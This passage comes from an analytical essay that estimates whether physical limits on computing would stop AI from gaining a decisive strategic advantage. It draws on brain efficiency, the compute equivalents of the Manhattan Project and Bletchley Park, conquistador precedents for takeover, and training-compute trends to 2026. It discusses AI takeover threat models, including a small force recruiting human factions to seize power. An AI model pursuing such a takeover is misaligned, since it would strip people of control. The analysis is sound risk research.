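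Two physicists whom Carlsmith consulted thought the brain was a long way from the Landauer limit. Jess Riedel of NTT Research expected the brain to perform far fewer useful bit erasures than the limit would allow at 20 watts. Most of the brain's activity, such as the upkeep of cells, produces heat but does no computing. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), he gives the example of the nerves that signal a leg to kick, which use far more energy than the message requires. Some biological signals use billions of molecules to convey about 5 bits.

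David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute made a similar judgement in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020). He had worked on ribosomes, the structures that build proteins, and found that they operate only about two orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit. He expected neurons to be much less efficient because they use very complicated machinery to send a single bit, though he said he didn't know. He also thought the brain's huge energy needs were a reason to presume that evolution had optimised it heavily. Both opinions could be true if evolution found a very good design among those that living cells can build, but all such designs are far from the limit.

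### Would a near-optimal brain mean slow progress?

Even if Cannell is right that conventional hardware can never be much more efficient than the brain, his conclusion about AI also depends on the premise that far exceeding human ability requires more operations per joule. That premise could be false for several reasons.

The simplest way to do more computing than a brain is to use more power. A brain runs on 20 watts because that is what our ancestors could find enough food to supply, and childbirth limits its size. A 100-megawatt data centre has five million times as much power, so it could be a hundred times less efficient than a brain and still do 50,000 times as much computing.

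Some of that power could be used to run minds faster. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that a brain-like chip would use about 10 watts at the brain's top rate of about 1,000 steps per second, and about 10 kilowatts at a million steps per second. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a mind that thought a thousand times faster than a person would use a dollar's worth of electricity an hour. Nobody has built such a chip, and Cannell argues that graphics chips can't do the same because they spend too much time and energy fetching weights from memory. But his limit on efficiency does little to prevent such speed, which he agrees is probably the largest single effect of digital minds.

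Power could also run larger minds. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and humans can do science, which no number of chimpanzees can do. A commenter on DaemonicSigil's post asked why another threefold increase should achieve nothing. Cannell answered that the decisive change was language, which let each person learn from everyone who had lived before. He sees that as a rare event that a bigger brain wouldn't automatically repeat, though he expects larger systems to gain new skills. Neither argument is strong, because both rest on a single historical case.

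Better software could also bring gains, because limits on energy per operation don't determine how many operations a task needs. Cannell argues that evolution worked on the brain's learning methods for as long as it worked on the brain's hardware, so those methods are probably efficient too. He admits that this argument is "softer and less quantitative". His critics replied that people differ enormously in what they can do, although their brains use similar amounts of energy. Cannell attributes the differences to training and to small advantages that multiply. Forethought estimates that software has twice as many orders of magnitude of improvement left as chip efficiency, so most of the room for growth would remain even if chip efficiency stopped improving.

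The argument works best against the scenario Cannell wrote it to oppose, in which an AI becomes a million times more capable overnight on its existing computers, or quickly designs hardware a million times better. If conventional chips can improve by only one or two orders of magnitude, hardware that much better can't be conventional. The AI would have to get the rest of the gain from software, or wait for people or machines to make more chips. One critic accepted most of Cannell's technical claims but still thought they fell far short of ruling out a takeoff, because a takeoff needs only one workable route.

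A participant in the prize discussion thought that efficiency hardly mattered. If a computer with human-level ability used a thousand times as much power as a brain, or 20 kilowatts, its electricity would cost $2 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. That is less than the minimum wage in many rich countries, so companies would buy many such computers even if chips never improved again.

Cannell replied that the world produces less than 5 terawatts (5 × 10^12 watts) of power, and that all of it would support only 250 million AI systems at 20 kilowatts each. He also said that chips would run out long before electricity did, and that energy efficiency matters much more for robots, which have to carry their power with them.

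The reply shows that present power supplies would limit the number of human-level AI systems, but the limit of 250 million is very high. These systems wouldn't sleep, so each could work as many hours as four people with 40-hour weeks, making them equivalent to a billion workers. Even 1 per cent of the power would run 2.5 million of them, which could work as many hours as ten million people.

Chips are the tighter constraint, as Cannell says. At the 2023 prices given earlier, an H100 and its electricity cost about 75 cents an hour over a five-year life. A mind that needs one brain-equivalent would cost less than a dollar an hour. One that needs 10^17 FLOP/s, the upper end of Carlsmith's range, and can't share its chips with other copies would cost about $75 an hour. That is too expensive to replace most workers but cheap for a good scientist or engineer. At that price, a 200-fold improvement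 in chips would matter a great deal if it made them cheaper to buy as well as to run.

Cannell's own forecast is ambitious. In *Brain Efficiency*, he estimates that graphics chips could run brain-sized models on 1 kilowatt each or less if people understood what is still unknown about the brain, and that the world could support billions of these models without a dramatic increase in power production. Later, with brain-like chips that use 10 watts, he expects that the world could support up to a trillion, and that its economy would be at least a hundred times larger.

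## How much thinking went into advantages that proved decisive in the past?

If running one human mind takes about 10^15 FLOP/s (the brain-equivalent), a large data centre could run many thousands of minds. Whether that would be enough to gain a decisive advantage depends on how many minds would have to work on it, and for how long. Past cases allow a rough estimate, because people have occasionally gained great military advantages through concentrated intellectual work. The best-documented example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

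### The size of the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project grew out of small-scale research on nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. The US government spent about $15 million on this research between 1939 and 1941, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein in *The Manhattan Project*. The Army began building a weapons industry in late 1942, and in 1944 it spent $15 million every six days. The first bomb exploded in July 1945, less than three years after the Army took over.

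The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Many more people took part, because turnover was high. At Hanford, the site in Washington state that made plutonium, a fifth of the construction workers left each month. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) assumed that the whole project had to replace about 17 per cent of its workers each month, and estimated that 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* compares the project's plant and labour force to those of the American car industry.

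Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* takes its figures from the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission. The figures cover spending through the end of 1945 and are not adjusted for inflation.

| Item | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee, mainly uranium enrichment | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, plutonium production | 390 | 21% |
| Raw materials, mostly uranium | 103 | 5% |
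| Los Alamos, New Mexico, bomb design | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Overheads and heavy water plants | 64 | 3% |
| **Total** | **1,890** | **100%** |

The total is about $30 billion in 2012 dollars, a little under 1 per cent of what the United States spent on the war.

The employment totals do not separate scientists and engineers from other workers. The official personnel history by the Manhattan District, the Army organisation in charge, gives partial figures. Outside Los Alamos, 68,928 people worked in operations and research in May 1945, but most of them ran the plants. By the time of the Hiroshima bombing, the Army had also picked more than 3,600 soldiers for scientific and technical jobs. Los Alamos National Laboratory reports that only about 29 per cent of the men in the Army's technical detachment had college degrees, and that some were mechanics and machinists.

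Spending gives another estimate of the number of researchers. Los Alamos, the other research contracts and the research laboratory at Oak Ridge together cost $171 million. If half of this went on pay, at an average of $5,000 a year, it paid for about 17,000 researcher-years, or about 5,700 people at a time over three years. The salary is a guess, but pay above $9,000 needed special approval from the Under Secretary of War, so the average can't have been much higher.

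Counting only Los Alamos, where a couple of thousand people worked for about two and a half years, gives a low estimate of 5,000 person-years. Assuming that a quarter of the 68,928 people were scientists and engineers, and that they all worked for three years, gives a high estimate of 52,000.

### From researcher-years to FLOP

Suppose that a researcher thinks about the project for 2,000 hours a year and that matching this thought takes one brain-equivalent. The middle estimate becomes

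17,000 years × 2,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

Dividing the amount of computation by a chip's efficiency in FLOP/J gives the energy required. A leading chip of 2026 achieves about 10^13 FLOP/J with 8-bit numbers, so the work takes 1.2 × 10^13 joules, or 3.4 gigawatt-hours. The table repeats the calculation for the estimated CMOS limit at 8 bits, 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/J, and for Forethought's Landauer-based bound of 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J. The last row covers the entire workforce, as though all 125,310 people had worked for three years and spent every working hour thinking.

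| Who counts | Person-years | FLOP | Chips of 2026 | CMOS limit | Landauer bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos only | 5,000 | 4 × 10^25 | 1 GWh | 8 MWh | 0.3 kWh |
| Researchers, from spending | 17,000 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 3.4 GWh | 28 MWh | 1.1 kWh |
| Researchers and many plant engineers | 52,000 | 4 × 10^26 | 10 GWh | 87 MWh | 3.5 kWh |
| Everyone | 376,000 | 3 × 10^27 | 75 GWh | 630 MWh | 25 kWh |

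With 4-bit arithmetic, the figures at the CMOS limit would be a quarter as large. People on the project also worked more than 2,000 hours a year. Hanford's construction crews worked 54-hour weeks for much of the time, which would raise the figures by about a third.

The middle estimate for the researchers is about 12 times the training compute that Cannell attributes to GPT-4. NVIDIA's planned 100-megawatt site could do that much computation in nine days, and the whole workforce's in about six and a half months. At the 2023 price of 75 cents for an hour of an H100 and its electricity, the researchers' computation would cost about $25 million.

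Uncertainty about how much computation the brain performs affects these estimates much more than uncertainty about the number of researchers. At 10^17 FLOP/s per mind, the upper end of Carlsmith's main range, the researchers' work becomes 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP, and the same site would need almost two and a half years. At 10^13 FLOP/s, it would need about two hours. All these figures assume software that uses its computation as well as a physicist does, and they exclude the computation needed to train it.

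Even the highest of these estimates is tiny compared with what physics allows. If the bomb had required only thinking, the physical limits of computing would not prevent another advance of the same size.

### What thinking could not replace

Thinking was a small part of what the atomic bomb required, at least as measured by money. Research took $171 million, or 9 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) shows that about 80 per cent went on plants for making fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, likewise regarded the scientists' work as crucial but as only one of many critical components, according to *Groves and the Scientists*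 (Goldberg, 1995).

Energy use shows the same imbalance. Oak Ridge used about 1 per cent of the electricity generated in the United States, which was very roughly 250 terawatt-hours a year at the time. Its share was therefore about 2.5 terawatt-hours, or about 700 times the energy it would take to run the researchers' thinking on present chips.

This was because natural uranium contains only 0.72 per cent uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. Uranium-235 is chemically identical to the rest of the uranium, so the plants had to separate it by its small difference in mass. The first plant raised its share to 0.86 per cent, the next to 23 per cent and the last to an average of 84 per cent. Even with a better theory of the atom, producing a kilogram of enriched uranium would have required machinery of some kind.

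Labour was scarce too, and the project relied on wartime government powers to get it. In 1944 Hanford and Oak Ridge were 2,500 electricians short, so the War Department arranged to borrow them from other employers for ninety days at a time. When one plant needed 190 machinists and toolmakers, officials took them from other urgent war work over their employers' protests.

The budget understates the role of thought in some ways. Much of the engineers' work designing the plants appears in the accounts as construction. The project's patent office recorded 5,600 inventions, ranging from methods of handling raw ore to the bomb itself. Scientists cost little relative to the whole project but were hard to replace. According to the Manhattan District's history, many asked for higher salaries than officials thought justified, and got them because the project could not succeed without their work.

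Better thinking might also have reduced the need for industry. The Manhattan Project abandoned centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate the isotopes, because other methods looked more promising. German and Austrian scientists working in the Soviet Union perfected the centrifuge after the war, and modern ones need only about a fiftieth as much electricity as gaseous diffusion, the method used in the project's most expensive plant. A cleverer designer might have seen the centrifuge's potential in 1942 and built a much smaller factory. That possibility is the best reason to doubt that the project's ratio of thought to industry would apply to a superhuman AI. But the centrifuge took years of experiments to perfect, and the AI would have to run experiments too.

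Some of the missing knowledge could come only from measurement. When Los Alamos opened in 1943, nobody knew how many neutrons a plutonium nucleus releases when it splits, although the government had already committed large sums to making plutonium on the assumption that the number was high enough. The following year, tests that had to wait for reactor-made plutonium showed that it would start to react too early in the simple gun-type bomb the laboratory was designing. The laboratory had to switch to implosion, a much harder design that it had begun to study as a fallback.

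The estimate of 17,000 researcher-years also leaves out the physics that came before the project. If 2,000 physicists worked throughout the 43 years between the discovery of X-rays in 1895 and the discovery of fission in 1938, they put in 86,000 researcher-years. That is equivalent to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the middle estimate for the project. The figure of 2,000 is only illustrative, and most of these physicists worked on other problems. An AI trained on the scientific literature would inherit such knowledge, as the Manhattan Project did, but its rivals would inherit it too.

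### Able physicists and no bomb

Germany had the same literature and some of the world's best physicists. In early 1942 the German army reviewed their work and decided against a major effort. Wellerstein writes that the army judged a bomb technically feasible but too slow, costly and risky for a war it expected to win soon. The German programme never went beyond the laboratory stage, according to Atomic Archive.

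American leaders nearly came to the same conclusion. A British report changed their minds. It was based on the work of two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who had calculated that a bomb would need much less enriched uranium than people believed. Their figure was too low, and the Germans had a more accurate one. Even if the calculation took Frisch and Peierls a month, it was about a hundred-thousandth of the thinking the project later required. But it helped to start the project, partly because it was wrong, so the amount of computation behind a thought like this is a poor guide to its influence.

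The Soviet Union is a better test of how useful knowledge is without industry. Its scientists knew from August 1945 that a bomb was possible, and spies had given them details of the American design. They still needed four years to build one, and Wellerstein cites estimates that the project used about 600,000 people, about as many as the American project had hired in total by the end of 1946. The stolen designs saved the Soviet Union much research and many mistakes, but it still had to find the uranium and build the reactors and plants.

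### Four years of monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. In that time the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year, and the Chinese Communists came close to winning their civil war. The monopoly helped to end the war with Japan but did not give the United States control of the world.

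One explanation is that the advantage was smaller than it looked. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946 and thirteen in 1947, and could deliver them only by propeller aircraft. The Manhattan Project's expensive plants declined after the war, and the nuclear programme languished until the late 1940s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*. Thirteen bombs could have destroyed several cities but would not have enabled the United States to occupy a country the size of the Soviet Union.

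Another explanation is that the United States could have turned its lead into a larger advantage but chose not to. It could have built bombs faster and threatened to attack any country that tried to make its own. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage by what a project could do, so a government's restraint doesn't prove that it lacked one. This explanation is more plausible for the end of the period than for the beginning, because the American stockpile had grown to more than a hundred bombs by 1949.

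The atomic bomb took 10^26 FLOP of thought and a national industrial effort to build. It was decisive against Japan, which had already lost most of its navy and merchant fleet. Dominating every other country would have required more, and no historical case shows how much more.

### Bletchley Park

Factories matter less in codebreaking, which needs no rare material and consists of finding patterns in intercepted text. During the Second World War, the British staff at Bletchley Park read much of the enemy's secret radio traffic, including German messages encrypted with the Enigma machine. They used machines for part of the search for patterns.

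The staff grew from about 200 at the start of the war to about 9,000 in early 1945. If the growth was steady, they worked about 25,000 person-years. That is equivalent to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than the middle estimate for the Manhattan Project's researchers. Most were clerks, typists, translators and machine operators, and the codebreakers numbered in the hundreds. A program could do much of the routine work with far less computing power than a human brain's equivalent.

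By the end of the war, Bletchley Park had ten Colossus computers, electronic machines that helped to break the cipher used by the German high command. The later version examined about 25,000 characters a second, and this speed mattered because the codebreakers knew exactly what to compute. If each character took 100 logical steps, ten machines running for eleven months would have performed about 7 × 10^14 steps. An Nvidia H100 chip does more arithmetic operations than that in one second.

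Bletchley's codebreakers had learned some of what they knew from others. Polish mathematicians worked out the wiring of the military Enigma in 1932, with the help of documents that a German had sold to French intelligence, and shared their methods with Britain in 1939. When the German navy added a fourth rotor to its submarines' Enigma machines in February 1942, Bletchley lost access to their messages for ten months. It regained access largely thanks to codebooks that British sailors had taken from a sinking submarine.

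Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later wrote the official history of British wartime intelligence, thought codebreaking had shortened the war by at least two years. Nobody can test this claim, because the Allies would have fought differently without the decrypts, and the atomic bomb would have been ready in 1945 regardless. But few historians doubt that codebreaking saved many ships in the Atlantic, and it cost far less than the bomb. This is the best historical evidence that thinking can yield a large strategic gain without requiring a new industry.

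The gain still depended on having forces that could act on the information. Before German paratroops attacked Crete in May 1941, the British commander knew from decrypts roughly when and where they would land, but he still lost the island within two weeks. German naval codebreakers also read the main Allied convoy cipher for much of 1942 and early 1943, and used what they read to direct submarines. Intelligence gave the Allies an advantage only to the extent that they were better at it than Germany, and only while Germany kept trusting its own cipher machines.

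### A few hundred men against an empire

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and published by AI Impacts, presents three cases from the early sixteenth century in which small European forces gained power over much larger populations.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and he captured the Aztec capital in 1521. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean to try to control its trade.

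In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo used these cases to argue against the assumption that a group must be more powerful than the rest of the world combined to take it over. He had heard this assumption from Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, among others, and calls it a simplistic model of how military conflict works. He attributes the conquests to moderately better technology and to strategic and diplomatic skill. The invaders set local powers against each other and gained strength as they went, so they never had to outmatch everyone at once.

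Converting thinking into FLOP gives odd results for Cortés's conquest of the Aztec empire. If an average of 1,000 Spaniards served under him for two and a half years, they had 2,500 person-years of thinking time, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The empire's perhaps five million inhabitants had 5,000 times as much. If the amount of thinking decided wars, Cortés would have lost. His success supports Kokotajlo's point that a small group can beat a much larger one, but it also shows that total brainpower is a bad measure of power. The outcome depended on who was thinking about the conflict, what they knew and what they could do about it.

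Historians give local allies much more credit for the Spanish conquests than they traditionally received. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall argues that the Spaniards could not have won without the divisions among native peoples and the diseases that Europeans brought. Tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities hostile to the Aztecs joined the siege of the capital, and made up about 98 per cent of Cortés's army. From their point of view, the war was partly a rebellion, with the Spaniards enlisted as well-armed allies. Pizarro also found allies among peoples whom the Incas had conquered.

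Kokotajlo can accept much of this, since recruiting allies is one of the skills he has in mind. An AI that took power with the help of human factions would fit the pattern. But an alliance depends on grievances that the newcomer doesn't create. If the Aztecs' neighbours had been content, 500 soldiers with the same skills would probably have died near the coast.

Disease is harder to fit into his account. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520, killed the new emperor and a large part of the population, and left the city much weaker before the siege. An epidemic may also have killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac a few years before Pizarro came. His sons then fought a civil war, which had only just ended when the Spaniards arrived. *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, written before its author studied the subject further, predicts he will conclude that disease mattered most in Peru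 by reducing the number of native troops and setting off the war. It also predicts that guns mattered less than steel armour, horses and steel weapons, but gives only a 20 per cent chance that this ranking is exactly right.

Kokotajlo's main reply to the objection that disease explains European conquests is the Portuguese case, since epidemics did not help Europeans in Asia. But Afonso's achievement was narrower, because he took harbours that ships with heavy guns could defend and did not conquer the large states inland. In 1513 he also failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, which left a major trade route open to his rivals. His career is good evidence that a small force can dominate a trade network by holding key points, but weaker evidence that such a force can rule the people who use the network.

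Luck also played a part. In June 1520 Cortés lost more than half of his Spanish soldiers while fleeing the Aztec capital, and he might easily have died. Spain took longer to gain control than the dates of its famous victories suggest. The Incas besieged the Spaniards in Cuzco in 1536, and an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572. Kokotajlo says he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI, though he later reported that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion.

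### The cases that nobody picks

People remember all these episodes because they succeeded. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) mentions a survey in which journalists and historians ranked the bombing of Japan and the end of the war as the top story of the twentieth century. A sample of remembered successes can't show how often similar efforts fail.

Many large research efforts failed to produce a decisive advantage. By 1942 scientists in France, Germany, Britain, the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union had asked their governments to support research on military uses of fission. Only the American project, which absorbed the British one, produced a bomb during the war. Wellerstein thinks even this project could easily have been too late if it had been delayed by a few months. Thousands of German engineers and technicians developed the V-2, the first long-range ballistic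 missile, but it had almost no effect on the course of the war.

Many conquistadors failed. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Hernando de Soto led more than 600 through the south-east of North America from 1539, with horses, steel and experience from Peru. He died on the way, about half of his men were lost, and they conquered nothing. They had much the same equipment and skills as Pizarro's men but found no single empire whose ruler they could capture.

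This selection does not undermine the estimates of how much thinking the successful projects used. They range from about 2 × 10^24 FLOP for Pizarro's 168 men over a year and a half to a high estimate of about 4 × 10^26 FLOP for the Manhattan Project's scientists and engineers. Those amounts were enough when combined with the factories, armies, allies, earlier discoveries and luck that these projects had. A better-organised group might have needed less, since the people involved wasted effort.

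The sample cannot support the prediction that anyone who applies 10^26 FLOP of expert thought will gain a decisive advantage. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site could do that much arithmetic about 50 times a year, and so could any rival with a similar site. If AI could replace expert thinkers, that amount of thought would no longer be scarce, and the advantage would go to whoever had more of the other things the winners needed. An estimate of the odds would have to include failures such as Narváez and the V-2 engineers as well as successes such as Pizarro and Los Alamos.

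## How much computing does it take to train AI that does expert work, and how low could that fall?

The estimate of 10^26 FLOP for the Manhattan Project's researchers leaves out the compute needed to train software that can think like a physicist.

### What developers have disclosed

Anyone who knows a language model's size and how much text it learned from can estimate its training compute. For each token of text, the computer does about two operations per parameter (each of the model's adjustable numbers) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives

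training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count toward training compute. Qwen3-235B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, has 22 billion active parameters and learned from 36 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 2.2 × 10^10 × 3.6 × 10^13 = 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The same calculation gives 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP for GLM-4.5, from another Chinese company, Zhipu. Both are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters.

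The leading American AI companies usually don't tell competitors how much computing they use to train their models. Anthropic partly broke with this practice on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates had typically been too high.

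At full speed, NVIDIA's planned 100-megawatt site could do that much computing in about a week, for about $21 million at 2023 prices. Chips rarely run at full speed during training, so a real run would perhaps take two or three times as long and cost two or three times as much.

"Most" allows for exceptions, which may be the most capable models. In a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from hardware and prices, argued that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP. He thought the same was probably true of Opus 5.5. His working figure for Fable 5 is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and he expects about 1.5 × 10^27 for a larger model whose training Anthropic has postponed to January 2027. These are guesses, which he had just lowered because of Kaplan's disclosure. He had previously expected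 6 × 10^27 for the 2027 model, although that figure assumed less precise arithmetic.

Other companies may use more computing to train their models. Anthropic's cofounder Sam McCandlish said the company cannot see its rivals' figures but believes it trains more efficiently than they do, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
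|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | Published size and token count |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Perhaps 10^25 | Cannell's estimate |
| GLM-4.5 and Qwen3-235B (2025) | 4.4 to 4.8 × 10^24 | Published sizes and token counts |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10^26 | Kaplan |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | Perhaps 3 × 10^26 | Nesov's guess |
| GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 (2026) | Undisclosed | |

### What that much computing buys

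AI models now do some work at the level of the best human experts. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859.

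These proofs do not show that 10^26 FLOP of training is enough for great mathematics, because the models' training compute is undisclosed. The compute they used to search for proofs is also undisclosed and could have been very large.

The evaluation group METR has tested models, including the Claude models, on more ordinary work. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, most of them in software. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about one hour.

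METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, and everyday research is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

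Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 82 per cent. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. However, two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

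Training runs of around 10^26 FLOP, or a few times that, have produced AI that does days of skilled technical work when a computer can check the result, but not yet a reliable substitute for a research employee. It is unclear whether more computation would close this gap. The two models in Epoch's comparison are about equal on its benchmark index but 17 points apart on its real tasks, so something other than general capability also affects how well models do such work, perhaps the way each company trained its model.

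### A human lifetime of learning

People learn to do expert work with much less. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, and at one brain-equivalent that makes

9.5 × 10^8 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 10^24 FLOP

Forethought uses the same total of about 10^24 FLOP per lifetime. By this measure, training Qwen3-235B took about as much computation as five human lifetimes of learning, and training a 10^26 FLOP model takes as much as a hundred. These ratios depend on the estimate of the brain's speed, and Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP per lifetime. If the top of that range is right, Anthropic already trains most of its models with less computation than a person needs.

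People need far less text than language models do. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 330 million words in 30 years, while Qwen3-235B was trained on roughly 100,000 times as many tokens. Counting words exaggerates the difference because it leaves out what people learn by seeing, moving and trying things, but language models clearly learn less from each sentence than people do.

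A stronger objection is that the 10^24 FLOP figure leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the structure, instincts and way of learning of a baby's brain. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) estimates that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history together performed about 10^41 FLOP.

If training had to repeat that process, physical limits would matter a great deal. At the estimated CMOS limit for 8-bit arithmetic, 10^41 FLOP would take about 8 × 10^25 joules, as much energy as the world uses in 130,000 years. Even at Forethought's Landauer bound, it would take as much as the world uses in five years.

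There are good reasons to think training doesn't have to repeat evolution's search. Evolution searches blindly, testing each design by letting an animal live and die, while engineers can reason about what to try next. Today's models do expert mathematics, and training them almost certainly took many orders of magnitude less than 10^41 FLOP. They also benefit from some of evolution's results, because their training text records what human brains have thought and discovered.

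Byrnes adds that the brain's basic design must be fairly simple because it has to fit in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes, and only some of them concern the brain. This limits how complicated the brain's learning method can be, but not how hard that method is to find, just as a short password can take a very long time to guess. The lifetime figure therefore shows how little computing training could take once somebody has the right algorithm, and excludes the work of discovering it.

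### How fast the requirement falls

Better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared how well models released between 2012 and 2023 predicted text, and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year. The paper's uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months per halving corresponds to a yearly factor between 1.8 and 5.3.

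*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, roughly twice the earlier estimate. The study combined many benchmarks into one scale to compare models that had never taken the same tests. Part of the difference between the estimates probably comes from what each study measured. Teaching a model to reason step by step improves its benchmark scores but may hardly change its ability to predict text.

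Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same kind of scale and allows a rough check. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, scored 131 in December 2024. It has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so its training took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, a twelfth of Cannell's figure for GPT-4. The computing needed therefore fell twelvefold in 21 months, or about fourfold a year.

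The two scores have overlapping margins of error. Microsoft also trained Phi-4 partly on text that larger models had written, and its 8 × 10^23 FLOP doesn't include the computation that went into those models. A developer without a larger model to learn from would need more computation, so rates based on small models can understate how much it takes to train one independently.

The table shows how long the requirement would take to fall from 10^26 FLOP at each of Ho's two rates, taken as threefold and sixfold. The third row uses the 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s gaming card from Byrnes's estimate of the brain.

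| Training compute | What it amounts to | At threefold a year | At sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4, by Cannell's estimate | 2 years | 1.3 years |
| 10^24 FLOP | A human lifetime of learning | 4 years | 2.6 years |
| 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP | One RTX 4090 at full speed for a year | 10 years | 6 years |
| 10^14 FLOP | Twelve orders of magnitude less | 25 years | 15 years |

The upper rows are plausible forecasts. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would take a hundred H100s about four months at full speed, which thousands of companies could afford. The lower rows depend on the trend continuing far beyond anything researchers have observed.

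Algorithms have also become more important relative to hardware. Ho and his coauthors concluded in 2024 that growth in computing had contributed more to progress since 2012 than better algorithms. Kaplan now writes that algorithmic progress has dominated in recent years, and *My picture of the present in AI* puts its share of overall progress at perhaps 60 or 80 per cent. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks that a developer with no limits on its research might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any single training run. It would still need a great deal of computing for experiments.

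### Did progress speed up in 2026?

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and the training process strengthens whatever worked. Developers track pretraining with a number called loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better.

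In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these results for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would take six and a half years at the old rate and eleven months at the new one.

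The data do not support the conclusion that the compute needed for training is now falling seven times as fast as before. OpenAI has not said how much computation each model used, so bigger training runs could explain part of the improvement. Its models may also have learned from more code that resembles the test sample.

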